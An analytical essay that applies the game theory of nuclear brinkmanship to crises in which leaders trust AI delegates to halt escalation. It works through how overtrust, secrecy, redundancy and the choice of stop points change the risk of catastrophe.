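# Brinkmanship when leaders expect their AI systems to stop short of catastrophe

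## How brinkmanship works and where an automatic halt enters

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make a rival back down. The disaster can be something other than war, as when an employer and a union hold out until the last hour before a strike that would ruin both. In *Lecture 9*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) insists that the risk must be shared, and calls someone "just an idiot" for rocking a boat when only the other passenger can swim.

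The word "brinkmanship" dates from 1956, when the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson used it to mock John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State. Dulles had told *Life* magazine that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was "the necessary art". Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, points out that he was talking about risks run against an enemy without nuclear weapons. Later theory about brinkmanship mostly concerns two sides that can destroy each other.

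In the theory of brinkmanship, fear of losing control is much of what makes a rival give in and what keeps the side making the threat from going too far. Leaders who hand part of a crisis to AI systems, and trust those systems to stop escalation in time, may feel less of this fear. Whether that makes crises more dangerous depends on how the fear affects each side's decisions.

### The credibility problem

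In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling notes that nobody doubts the United States would fight for California. But he had heard Frenchmen wonder whether it would fire missiles at Russia if Russia attacked France. Their doubt was reasonable, since Russia could fire missiles at the United States in return.

A leader makes a threat to prevent something. Once the threat has failed, there is nothing left to prevent, and carrying it out would only add the leader's own country to the losses. A rival can work this out beforehand and may not believe the threat. Slantchev imagines a Soviet invasion of a small country with a million people, and doubts that Washington could have credibly threatened Moscow's ten million in reply.

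Making the threat vague does not make it credible. As Schelling (1960) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a leader who warns only that retaliation *may* follow has admitted that it may not. The leader still decides whether to retaliate, and the rival will expect the leader to choose survival.

Strategists often model brinkmanship as chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to yield and the worst outcome follows if neither does. Two drivers speed toward each other, and whoever swerves alone loses face. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, called it a sport of "youthful degenerates" that the governments of East and West had adapted into policy. In an example with made-up numbers, winning is worth 1, a mutual swerve 0, swerving alone −1 and a crash −1,000. If one driver thinks the other will hold course with probability *p*, then holding course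 is worth (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and swerving is worth −*p*. Holding course is the better choice only when *p* is below one in a thousand, so each driver's decision depends on what they expect the other to do.

One way for a driver to change that expectation is to pull off the steering wheel and wave it out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schelling borrows a term from accident law and says the other driver now has the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision. Armies do something similar when they burn the bridge behind them. The tactic depends on the rival seeing it, and it guarantees a crash if the rival has also pulled off the steering wheel.

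Slantchev doubts that leaders would often commit themselves so completely. He thinks they would more likely keep a way out in case things became unbearable. But then each would expect the other to have one too, and both would press on confidently until they collided. This parenthetical remark comes close to describing the problem that would arise if leaders trusted AI systems to stop.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

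Schelling's answer to the credibility problem was to threaten a risk of war rather than war itself. In a threat that leaves something to chance, a leader creates a situation that could run out of control, and the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". A man who says he will tip a boat over and drown everyone in it will not convince his passenger, but he might if he starts rocking it. Similarly, a government that could never bring itself to choose certain nuclear war might accept a one-in-twenty chance of one. If the rival goes ahead regardless, the government still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war.

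The purest version of brinkmanship is a small box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins every day until the rival complies, and each spin has a known probability of setting off total war. The threatener cannot stop it and shows the rival that this is so. Schelling adds in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the rival then has less reason to sit through extra spins hoping the threatener will back down. The daily probability must still be small, or war may come before the rival has time to comply.

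Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope, not the sharp edge of a cliff where one can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. The slope steepens toward the chasm, anyone standing on it may slip, and neither that person nor the people watching can tell exactly how great the danger is. If two climbers are roped together, neither can frighten the other by threatening to jump, but either can move down to a place where he may fall "in spite of his own best efforts to save himself" and take the other along.

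Slantchev uses a modified game of chess, taken from Schelling, to show the difference between certain disaster and a risk of it. The players add a fourth outcome, disaster, which is worse for both than losing. In one version, disaster happens as soon as one player's queen and the other player's knight have both crossed the middle of the board. Rational players never let this happen. Once one player has crossed, the other stays back, because crossing would cause the disaster. In a second version, a referee rolls a die each turn while both pieces are across, and only a six brings disaster. Both players may well cross in this version, and the one with less nerve retreats. If neither retreats, the chance that disaster has happened after five rolls is about 60 per cent.

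In the second version, the players differ in their resolve, the greatest risk of catastrophe each will run to prevail. A single round of chicken cannot show this gradual rise in risk, which is one reason Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a chicken game played over time, with both sides making moves.

In a real crisis the die stands for many things. Schelling mentions false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, and mistakes about what the enemy intends. He also discusses at length how untidy government ordinarily is, with decisions that may depend on who is in the room or whether somebody has finished a study. When such things cause an escalation that no leader chose, it is usually called inadvertent escalation.

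Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists writing in *International Security* in 2023, think that Schelling's account leaves out the people making the decisions. Unless someone has built a doomsday machine, a leader must still choose to use nuclear weapons, even after an accident or a false warning, so chance has to work partly through that choice. Pauly and McDermott name three sources of risk: accidents, leaders' control of themselves, and leaders' control of others. On this view, each side often fears the other's anger or humiliation. The theorist Robert Powell had argued from much the same fact that if leaders keep control and act rationally, limited moves stay limited and nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that he underrated how unpredictable people are under threat. The dispute bears on AI because a system that stopped every runaway escalation, on both sides, would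 create the situation Powell described. Neither side would have reason to fear losing control of a crisis, so the credibility problem would return.

### A machine that retaliates and a machine that stops

Automation has long been part of brinkmanship, usually as a way to make war harder to avoid. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* imagined a doomsday device that nobody can switch off, and the Soviet Dead Hand system later came closest to it in reality. Like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, building such a machine takes away its owner's chance to relent, so the threat becomes harder to withdraw. The adversary also has to know about the machine for the threat to work, and in the film the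 Soviets have not yet told the Americans.

Unlike a doomsday device, which removes a way out, an AI system trusted to stop adds one, and so makes a slip seem less likely to end in catastrophe. Leaders may also do better to keep the halt secret, because brinkmanship is meant to frighten the rival, and a rival who knows about the halt has less reason to be frightened.

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts for or advises a leader in a crisis and follows that leader's instructions. Suppose two navies face each other in a strait, and one government puts its delegate in charge of interceptions and radio jamming, with orders to go no further. This limit is the delegate's stop point, the level of escalation at which its owners have set it to halt. The halt is the delegate's act of stopping escalation before catastrophe.

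Raw risk is the chance that the crisis runs out of control if nothing halts it. Residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains after the halt has had its chance to work. The two differ by the halt's actual reliability, *h*, which is the true share of runaway escalations that it would stop:

residual risk = raw risk × (1 − *h*)

Leaders do not know *h*, so they use a believed reliability, *b*, which is the share they think the halt would stop. They estimate the risk as raw risk × (1 − *b*).

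The chess game shows how far the believed risk can differ from the true one. Suppose one player believes a halt will catch nine disasters in ten. To that player, the one-in-six risk on each roll becomes one in sixty, and the risk over five rolls falls from 60 per cent to about 8. If the halt catches only half of the disasters, the true risk over five rolls is about 35 per cent. The player may also go past five rolls, since a player who will tolerate a given residual risk can let the risk before the halt climb until the believed risk reaches that level.

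Slantchev argues that brinkmanship needs a blurred brink. If one side knows where the edge is, it can walk right up to it, and the other side may give in even though its rival knows they are still safe. An automatic halt seems to give leaders that kind of knowledge, but it cannot prevent much of the danger. The AI system can refrain from its own next step, but it cannot hold back a frightened captain on the other side, or a furious leader on its own side who overrides it. If both sides have halts, one false report fed to both systems might defeat them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

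### The argument as a chain

The worry that confidence in control might be dangerous dates back at least to the 1960s, when it was felt by Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". According to a 1965 review of his *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books, he had some sympathy with people who feared that the more both sides believed in nuclear bargaining, the more likely they would be to try it and see it escalate. He also thought that after enough rounds of chicken "the hypothetical danger of war may look less real than the tangible gains". A trusted automatic halt could speed this up, because a crisis that ends quietly looks like proof that the halt works, even if nothing tested it. Schelling had already warned against this kind of inference, noting that someone who survives one play of Russian roulette has not learned that the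 game is safe.

Kahn's work can also support the other side of the argument. He expected nuclear states with reliable command and control to respond to an attack with extreme caution rather than blindly, according to extracts from the same book published by the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he directed. If AI delegates made control more reliable, they might make crises safer. A good halt could also justify some extra boldness. The argument that AI delegates would make crises more dangerous depends on several things being true at once, and no known study tests them all together.

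1. Leaders in a crisis fear losing control of it. Letters, recordings and memoirs from past crises bear on this, with more weight on what leaders said in private, since in public they had reason to perform.

2. The fear restrains them. Kahn believed it did: in his view the fear that the other side would react, or overreact, was likelier to deter escalation than the cost of the escalation itself. The historical record is harder to read here, because a leader who backed down may have had other reasons. Survey experiments and war games can vary the danger and hold the rest of the situation still, though their players risk nothing real.

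3. A halt that leaders trust weakens the fear. Experiments with people are again the nearest evidence. Machines already in use that people expect to give way or stop provide a rougher test, with lower stakes but real ones.

4. With less fear, leaders go further. Formal theory can work out when this follows and whether the extra boldness cancels the protection that the halt provides. Conduct around deployed machines can show whether people behave as the theory predicts.

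5. The rival does the same. This requires rivals who have delegates of their own and rely on them, so government documents on what states have delegated, and what they have promised to keep in human hands, matter most.

6. The restraint that each side expected from the other is gone. Here Slantchev's two drivers return, each sure that the other has kept an escape clause. Theory can say what happens when both sides count on a halt, their own or the other's. Simulated crises played by AI models bear on a different part of the problem, which is whether such systems stop when their instructions tell them to, and so on how far *b* may exceed *h*.

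## What theory says about one leader who trusts the halt

How far a leader who trusts the halt could escalate depends on how much risk the leader would have accepted without it. Suppose winning a crisis is worth 1 to the leader, backing down is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −19. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and most leaders would surely rate a nuclear war as far worse than −19. If the leader can win by running a risk *p* of catastrophe, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) − 19*p*, or 1 − 20*p*. This is better than backing down whenever *p* is below one in twenty, so the greatest tolerable risk, *p*\*, is 5 per cent.

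### How a halt moves the limit

If the leader now has an AI delegate and believes it will stop nine in ten runaway escalations, *b* is 0.9. The new limit depends on how the halt affects the contest.

In the strait where two navies face each other, the delegate might break off an interception that was about to end in a collision, while both fleets stay where they are. The halt has removed the slip, the contest goes on, and the leader can still win. The leader will tolerate a believed risk of 5 per cent, so the greatest tolerable raw risk is

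*p*\* / (1 − *b*) = 0.05 / 0.1 = 50 per cent.

If the halt is as good as the leader believes, the residual risk at this limit is 5 per cent, the same as with no halt, because the leader takes enough extra risk to offset all of the added protection. If the halt stops only half of runaway escalations, the residual risk is 25 per cent, but the leader still thinks it is 5 per cent.

Alternatively, the delegate might stop the collision by pulling its fleet out of the strait. The contest then ends and the leader gets 0, the same as for backing down, so a slip forfeits the prize even when the halt works. With a raw risk of *r*, the gamble is worth (1 − *r*) − 19*r*(1 − *b*). This stays above zero until *r* reaches 1 / (1 + 19(1 − *b*)), which is 34.5 per cent when *b* is 0.9. At that limit the residual risk is 3.4 per cent if *h* is 0.9 and 17 per cent if *h* is 0.5.

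| Leader's trust | Raw limit, contest goes on | Residual risk | Raw limit, halt ends contest | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Accurate (*b* = 0.9, *h* = 0.9) | 50% | 5% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| Excessive (*b* = 0.9, *h* = 0.5) | 50% | 25% | 34.5% | 17% |
| Accurate (*b* = 0.5, *h* = 0.5) | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Too low (*b* = 0.5, *h* = 0.9) | 10% | 1% | 9.5% | 1% |

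If the leader judges the halt's reliability accurately, the residual risk at the limit never rises above 5 per cent. If a halt ends the contest, the risk falls below 5 per cent, because the leader still has a reason to avoid slips. The leader can then overestimate the halt's reliability slightly without pushing the risk above 5 per cent. At a believed reliability of 0.9, the risk passes 5 per cent only if the true reliability is below about 0.86. If the contest continues after a halt, any overestimate raises the residual risk at the limit above 5 per cent.

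Very good halts are different, because raw risk cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the contest goes on and *b* is 0.95 or more, the leader would accept an escalation that was certain to run out of control. The leader cannot take more raw risk than that, so further improvements in the halt increase safety. A halt that actually works 99 times in 100 keeps the residual risk at or below 1 per cent whatever the leader does. But if the leader believes the halt works 99 times in 100 and it actually works only 90, the risk could be 10 per cent.

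### Why leaders may stop short of the limit

At the limit, a leader is indifferent between pressing on and giving up, so a sensible leader will usually stop earlier. The calculation also assumes that running the risk guarantees victory if disaster does not strike, but in a real crisis it might only make the rival somewhat more likely to give in. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) gives the example of a state that would tolerate a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear strike to prevail but actually runs a risk of about 1.5 per cent.

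People can also escalate further than is rational. In the dollar auction, the highest bidder wins the prize, but the loser must pay too. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, observes that the rational solution is for one side to make a specific bid and the other to resign, but people in experiments keep bidding.

If a leader behaves the same with a halt as without one, the halt lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the raw risk, meaning the risk without a halt, is 4 per cent. A halt that stops nine escalations in ten cuts it to 0.4 per cent, and the leader would have to increase the raw risk tenfold, to 40 per cent, to cancel that benefit. If the halt stops only half of escalations, doubling the raw risk would be enough.

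The hard cases are leaders who were well inside their limit and change course because of the halt. An example in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (Kenkel and Schram, 2024) shows how this can happen, though it was built for another purpose. A defender in a dispute can choose a mild response, which carries a 5 per cent risk of war and otherwise secures 0.4 of the disputed asset, or a strong one, which carries a 20 per cent risk and otherwise secures 0.75. If war is worth −2 to the defender, the mild response has the higher expected value, 0.28 against 0.20. If war is worth −1, the strong response does, 0.40 against 0.33.

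Kenkel and Schram use the two values to represent a less resolute and a more resolute defender, but a halt could have the same effect as greater resolve. Suppose the halt works half the time, and the defender gets 0 when it does. A runaway escalation is then worth −1 on average instead of −2, so the defender switches to the strong response. The chance of catastrophe rises from 5 per cent to 10, even though the defender judged the halt's reliability correctly. The defender still chose well, since 0.40 is better than 0.28. But people in other countries who would suffer from the war face more danger without getting any share of the asset.

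With these numbers, accurate trust in the halt raises the chance of catastrophe if the halt works between about 27 and 75 per cent of the time. Below that range, the defender still chooses the mild response. Above it, the defender chooses the bolder response, but the halt stops enough wars to offset the added risk. If the halt works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent.

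Kenkel and Schram find that resolve pushes a state towards the riskier option across a wide class of "contests of nerves", in which states differ only in how bad war would be for them. This does not hold in a second example, where milder measures are also much less burdensome for the more resolute defender. That defender picks the mild response, while the less resolute one picks the strong response. An AI delegate might well be good at mild measures such as tracking ships or jamming radios. If it reduced their burden enough, it could draw a leader away from dangerous measures even as its halt made those look safer.

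### Missile defence as a comparison

The closest formal work on a leader with a safeguard comes from a debate about missile defence. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered deployment of a national system. Supporters argued that without one, "rogue states" with a few nuclear weapons could deter the United States from intervening against them. Powell asked how such a system would affect brinkmanship.

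He starts from resolve. If *w* is the value of prevailing, *s* the cost of submitting and *d* the cost of disaster, then

resolve = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

With the payoffs used above, this ratio is 1/20. O'Neill notes that writers on deterrence had used "resolve" vaguely, and that Powell's models justified defining it as such a ratio because the ratio helps determine who wins.

Powell then treats a crisis as an unusual auction. Each state bids the amount of risk it will run before quitting, and the higher bidder prevails. The crisis lasts until the lower bidder quits, so both states run the amount of risk that the lower bidder bid. A state that knows it will be outbid has no reason to bid, since it would face danger and still lose. So if both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at the start and there is no crisis, even if neither knows exactly how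 resolute the other is. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. Each then weighs a better chance of outlasting its rival against a greater chance of disaster.

In the full model, the United States decides whether to oppose a small nuclear state, and the small state decides whether to resist. If it does, the two start bidding. A shield of effectiveness *e* cuts the expected American cost of an attack from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*. The United States then behaves as if its resolve were

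(*w* + *s*) / (*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*).

With the payoffs of 1, 0 and −19, this gives the same limits as a halt that ends the contest. Most of the increase in the greatest tolerable risk of attack comes from improving shields that are already good. That risk is 5 per cent without a shield and 9.5 per cent with one that is 50 per cent effective. It reaches 21 per cent at 80 per cent effectiveness, 34.5 per cent at 90 per cent, and 51 per cent at 95 per cent.

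For his main example of missile defence, Powell assumes that the small state is probably very resolute. The United States is 90 per cent confident that the small state's resolve is at least 10 per cent, while the small state thinks there is an even chance that American resolve is 10 per cent or less. He also assumes that conventional fighting would do 1 per cent as much harm to the United States as a nuclear disaster would, and 10 per cent as much to the small state. He calls the results suggestive because he could reasonably have made other assumptions.

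Without a shield, the United States in this example usually stays out, and the danger is small. A mediocre shield changes little. As the shield gets better, the United States intervenes more often and accepts more risk, and the small state resists less often. But it also becomes less clear which side is more resolute, so more contests go badly. The probability of a nuclear attack rises until the shield is very effective, and only a nearly perfect shield brings it below its original level. The probability that a weapon strikes the United States also rises and later falls, even though the shield stops some attacks.

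This result is consistent with the table above, where accurate trust in a halt that ends the contest lowers the residual risk at the limit. Both can hold because the United States began far inside its limit. A shield lowers the greatest risk of being struck that the country would accept, but it also leads the country to enter crises it would otherwise have avoided.

Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, among others, had worried that leaders would put too much faith in missile defences. Powell shows that the danger can grow without that mistake, because in his model both states know how effective the shield is. The United States gets its way more often, so it is better off on average by its own reckoning, even though it is also more likely to be hit.

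Excessive trust would add to this. The reported design goal for the system was 95 per cent effectiveness, with 95 per cent confidence, against a small attack. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, thought it might achieve 80 to 90 per cent on the test range within a few years and would do much worse in operation. A president who believed the system was 95 per cent effective when it was only 80 per cent effective would underestimate the chance that an attack got through by a factor of four, and would push harder than a president who knew the truth.

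The example depends heavily on which side is likely to be more resolute at the start. If that were already the United States, a shield should make its advantage in resolve clearer, and by Powell's reasoning the crisis would become safer. But in an earlier model, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell found that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis, and that a more resolute state may be less likely to prevail. Correcting a leader's excessive trust would lower that leader's limit, but the effect on the whole crisis would also depend on what the rival believed.

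### Where a halt differs from a shield

Powell stresses that a missile shield only reduces the damage to its owner after a crisis has run out of control, and does not affect the process by which that happens. A halt acts earlier, so if the delegate stops a collision from turning into a war, it spares the rival's cities as well.

The rival's reaction therefore depends on what it believes about the halt. If the rival trusts the halt as much as the owner does, it can accept more raw risk too. Suppose the contest goes on after a halt, and the two sides have resolves of 5 and 8 per cent. A halt that works nine times in ten raises their raw limits to 50 and 80 per cent. The second side is still ahead by the same proportion, so the balance of resolve is no less clear. Powell's reason for expecting more danger therefore does not apply.

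If the rival doubts the halt but can see that the owner trusts it, the crisis is more like the one in Powell's model, because only the owner's limit has risen. A frightened rival may then give in sooner. A secret halt could be worse than either case, because its owner becomes bolder while the rival, with no reason to expect this, presses as hard as before. The shield in Powell's model at least leads some rivals not to resist.

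### What is neutral in the neutrality of escalation

A halt that both sides know and trust does more to slow the rise of danger in a crisis than to protect either side from it. The best-known result about the speed of that rise comes from Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation* (1986). In Powell's summary, the risk that states run in equilibrium does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous. If danger rises faster, states quit sooner, because they care about the risk and not about the time it takes to build up.

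If a halt caught nine disasters in ten in the chess game with the die, players who would have stayed for five rolls could stay for about 54 with the same chance of disaster. If that was the risk they were willing to run, the halt would lengthen the game without making them safer.

In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) model two sides climbing a scale of escalation, where disaster lies at a level that neither knows. They prove that the probability of peace, meaning the chance that somebody concedes before disaster, depends only on what the two sides have to gain, not on how dangerous each step is. Each side decides how far to climb before conceding. Going a little further brings both a chance that the rival concedes at that moment and a chance of disaster, and the best place to stop is where the two balance. If every step becomes half as dangerous, each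 side goes further until it has borne the same total danger as before, so the probability of peace stays the same.

The formula simplifies if disaster is worth 0, conceding 1 and winning 1 + *θ*, with *θ* the same for both sides. The probability of peace is then 2 / (2 + *θ*). The payoffs of −19, 0 and 1 used earlier are equivalent to *θ* = 1/19 on this scale, so the probability of peace is 38/39. Two rivals who would each tolerate a 5 per cent risk of disaster therefore run a risk of about 2.6 per cent between them, and in this model a gentler slope does not change that figure.

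The result depends on several assumptions:

- The scale has no top, and disaster becomes certain if both sides keep climbing.
- Danger builds up smoothly, with no level at which disaster suddenly becomes likely.
- Both sides know how danger rises with escalation, although neither knows where disaster lies.
- The payoffs for winning, conceding and disaster do not change as the crisis goes on.
- Each side's stakes are private and unrelated to the other's, and both sides judge gambles by their average payoff.
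- The two sides start out alike, apart from what each privately expects to gain.

Sorokin and Winter also have to choose among several possible equilibria. They do so by assuming a tiny chance that each side will never concede.

The neutral result does not cover changes in the stakes or in the consequences of disaster. In one example, when the average gain from winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the probability of peace falls from about 87 per cent to 81 per cent. The result does cover a halt that leaves the contest running, if both sides judge it accurately, because such a halt changes only how quickly danger builds up. It does not cover a halt that ends the contest, because turning most disasters into draws changes the payoffs.

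The neutrality result also fails when a leader trusts the halt too much, because it assumes that both sides know how danger rises. A leader who thinks each step of escalation is a tenth as dangerous as before, when it is actually half as dangerous, will escalate until the believed danger reaches the old level. The true danger will then be about five times that level. Estimating how far trust in real systems exceeds their reliability requires evidence from machines that people already expect to stop.

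A near-perfect halt can produce a better outcome than the neutral result. Real crises have limited room to escalate and may end for outside reasons, such as an election or a mediator's visit. If the halt is good enough, the two sides may run out of steps or time before their escalation offsets the safety it adds.

Sorokin and Winter conclude that hotlines, wider buffer zones, better early warning and tighter control over nuclear launches cannot be presumed to make peace more likely if they only make each step of escalation less dangerous, though they may help in other ways. The same applies to an accurately trusted halt that leaves the contest running.

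### When leaders cannot keep adjusting

Neutrality holds only if leaders can keep reconsidering and quit at any moment. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a conflict in which they cannot. A defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to press a claim, and the defender either gives way or fights. Once fighting begins, neither side makes further choices, and the war ends at random, either in victory for one side or in a nuclear exchange. Schram lists automated launch decisions among the factors that make an exchange more likely at any given time.

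It is harder for a leader to cancel out a halt's protection by taking more risk when the war could also end in an ordinary way at any moment. Suppose an ordinary ending is always nine times as likely as a nuclear one, so that 10 per cent of wars become nuclear. If a halt prevents nine in ten nuclear endings, and the fighting continues after each one it prevents, the figure falls to about 1.1 per cent. If the halt prevents only half, the figure falls to about 5.3 per cent.

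Leaders can still react to the halt before a war begins. If the halt catches nine in ten wars, wars would have to become about nine times as common to cancel its benefit. If it catches only half, they would have to become less than twice as common, and a leader who trusted the halt too much would be more willing to start them.

It is unclear which way leaders would react. In Schram's model, nuclear danger helps deterrence by frightening challengers but weakens it by making defenders less willing to fight back. Reducing the danger would reverse both effects, so a halt might embolden the challenger in one dispute and the defender in another.

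A later model by Powell, whose abstract the Rising Powers Initiative has posted, lets states choose how much force to use, but using more force also creates more nuclear risk. When this trade-off is sharper, highly violent conflict becomes less likely and low-level conflict more likely. A halt that both sides trusted would soften the trade-off, so by the same reasoning there might be fewer small clashes and more large battles.

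## What theory says when both rivals expect a halt

When both sides in a crisis have AI delegates, each side has its own halt. How safe these halts make the crisis depends on who knows about them and whether one working halt is enough to stop runaway escalation.

### When each leader knows only about their own halt

Suppose two leaders would each run at most a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each has secretly installed a halt that stops nine runaway escalations in ten. If the contest continues after a halt, each will accept a risk of up to 50 per cent before counting the halt. Each also assumes that the other has no halt and will give up at about 5 per cent, so both expect a short crisis and an easy win.

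Once the raw risk passes 5 per cent and neither leader has given way, each has to work out why the rival hasn't backed down. The rival may be more resolute than expected, which is a reason to quit, or may be bluffing and about to give way, which is a reason to stay. From the outside, a resolute government looks the same as one with a hidden halt. If both leaders decide that the other is bluffing, they could keep escalating until the raw risk is ten times what either thought the other would bear.

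Secrecy leaves some margin for safety because each leader ignores the rival's halt when estimating the danger. If either halt can stop the escalation alone and the two fail independently, both fail only one time in a hundred. At a raw risk of 50 per cent, the residual risk is 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the risk each leader was willing to accept.

### When the rival knows about the halt

A rival who knows about the halt and trusts it has much less to fear, so the more reliable the halt, the weaker its owner's threats. If the rival believes the halt works nine times in ten, even an escalation that is certain to run out of control carries only a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by the rival's estimate. A rival who would tolerate a 12 per cent risk will not back down, however far the escalation goes. If the rival believes the halt works 99 times in 100, the greatest possible threat is a 1 per cent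 risk, and even a rival with a 5 per cent limit has no reason to back down.

In his 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne finds the same problem in a self-driving car. Jaguar Land Rover designed a concept car with cartoon-like eyes above the front bumper that turn towards pedestrians about to cross. The car detects people with other sensors, and it should stop for anyone who steps out, at a crossing or not. Payne argues that if people were sure of this, they would walk into the road whenever they liked, and human drivers would cut in front of AI cars. He describes this as the reverse of the standoff between two drivers, since each person could be nearly certain that the "adversary" would back down. In his reading, the eyes are meant to make pedestrians imagine a driver who might not stop. "Without risk, there is no brinkmanship," he writes, and he thinks brinkmanship sometimes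 brings stability.

This is an argument by analogy, and studies of road traffic are a better guide to how people treat such cars. The eyes also lose their effect once pedestrians learn that the car always brakes.

A leader whose halt is weakening a threat has similar options. The leader can hide the halt, which leads back to the dangers of private trust, or switch it off where the rival can see. Switching it off is a milder version of throwing away the steering wheel, because the leader loses the automatic protection but can still choose to back down. It may not convince the rival, though, because a government might secretly turn the software back on, while a driver can't secretly recover the wheel.

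The leader could also keep the halt but move the stop point later. If a rival expects the delegate to stop at radio jamming, the leader can reset it to stop only after warning shots. A later halt probably works less often, since fewer steps remain between the stop point and catastrophe. Even so, this may be the most tempting choice, because it seems to strengthen the threat without giving up the protection.

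Payne also imagines a more aggressive "Universal Schelling Machine", which can escalate by itself and whose main purpose is to get what its owner wants. The owner might tell it not to devastate the planet, but Payne notes that this could be hard to reconcile with winning, because somebody has to decide how much escalation is too much. He thinks that if only one side has such a machine, the other has good reason to be afraid. If both have one, he does not assume that they would escalate to total destruction, but he cannot see at what point either would accept defeat, since machines do not feel intimidated as people do. He suggests that governments might still hold back, partly because nobody fully understands how these systems reach decisions. A halt that both sides trusted would remove much of that uncertainty.

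### When both sides count on both halts

Now suppose that both halts are public and both leaders trust them. Each works 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. If either halt is enough to prevent catastrophe, a runaway escalation ends in catastrophe only when both fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. Leaders who accept up to a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe would then accept even an escalation that was certain to run out of control.

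When two ships are about to collide, one halt may be enough, because the other ship can hold its course. Ending an exchange of fire takes both halts, because one side can stop shooting while the other carries on. If each halt works 90 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both work 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so the failure rate is 19 per cent. If the two halts always fail together from the same cause, the failure rate is 10 per cent.

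The table gives the residual risk when leaders go to their limits and the contest continues after a halt.

| What each leader counts on | Raw limit | Residual risk if either halt is enough | Residual risk if both fail together | Residual risk if both must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own halt only | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Either halt | 100% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| Both halts working | 26% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 5% |

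The worst case is when leaders think either halt is enough but both must work. They believe they are running a 1 per cent risk, but the true risk is 19 per cent. If a halt also ends the contest, so that its owner loses the prize, this reduces the risk only a little. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, 0 for backing down and −19 for catastrophe), the raw limit falls to 84 per cent and the true risk to 16 per cent.

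Real halts would probably share some causes of failure, such as a false report that reaches both or AI models trained on similar data. If one failure in ten comes from a shared cause, both halts fail about 1.8 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. If half come from shared causes, both fail about 5.3 per cent of the time, which is over the leaders' limit.

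Engineers use "redundancy" to mean having more safeguards than should be necessary. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists the three causes Sagan proposed: common mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. All three could affect rivals who each expect their AI systems to halt.

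An extra safeguard can introduce a common mode error, a fault that makes everything fail at once. An added guard, for example, might be working with the thieves. Similarly, two governments might link their AI systems so that both could stop together, but a fault in one system could then spread to the other through the link.

Social shirking happens when each guard leaves the work to the others. A government might likewise spend less on testing its own halt because its rival has one too. If the reliability of each halt fell from 90 per cent to 68, both would fail together about 10 per cent of the time. Even if either halt alone were enough to prevent catastrophe, the two would then be no better than a single halt that was 90 per cent reliable.

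Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard is there, which is what happens to the raw limits in the table.

When Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system, the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common mode error. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike redundant machine parts, affect one another's performance. He thought the same issues arise in almost any system where somebody must decide how many people to assign to safety. Governments set, test and pay for a halt, and they react to what their rivals have, even though the halt itself might look more like a machine part than a guard.

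### The contest over stop points

If neither side can threaten more than a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and both would tolerate 5 per cent, brinkmanship no longer gives either a reason to yield. The side whose AI system stops later may then win, because it is still pressing after the other has halted. Each leader therefore has a reason to set a later stop point.

Suppose each leader chooses an early or a late stop point before the crisis. If the settings match and there is no catastrophe, the sides split the prize and get 0.5 each. If they differ, the side with the later setting gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two late settings bring a chance *c* of catastrophe, which is still worth −19 to each side. One leader's payoffs are then:

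| | Rival stops early | Rival stops late |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader stops early** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Leader stops late** | 1 | 0.5 − 19.5*c* |

If *c* is above about 2.6 per cent, the leaders are again playing chicken, but now through the settings that determine when their AI systems stop. Each leader wants to stop late if the rival stops early, and early if the rival stops late.

In one equilibrium of this game, each leader picks a setting at random, with odds that leave the other leader indifferent between the two settings. If *c* is 10 per cent, each leader chooses the late setting about 26 per cent of the time. Both choose it 6.6 per cent of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 0.66 per cent.

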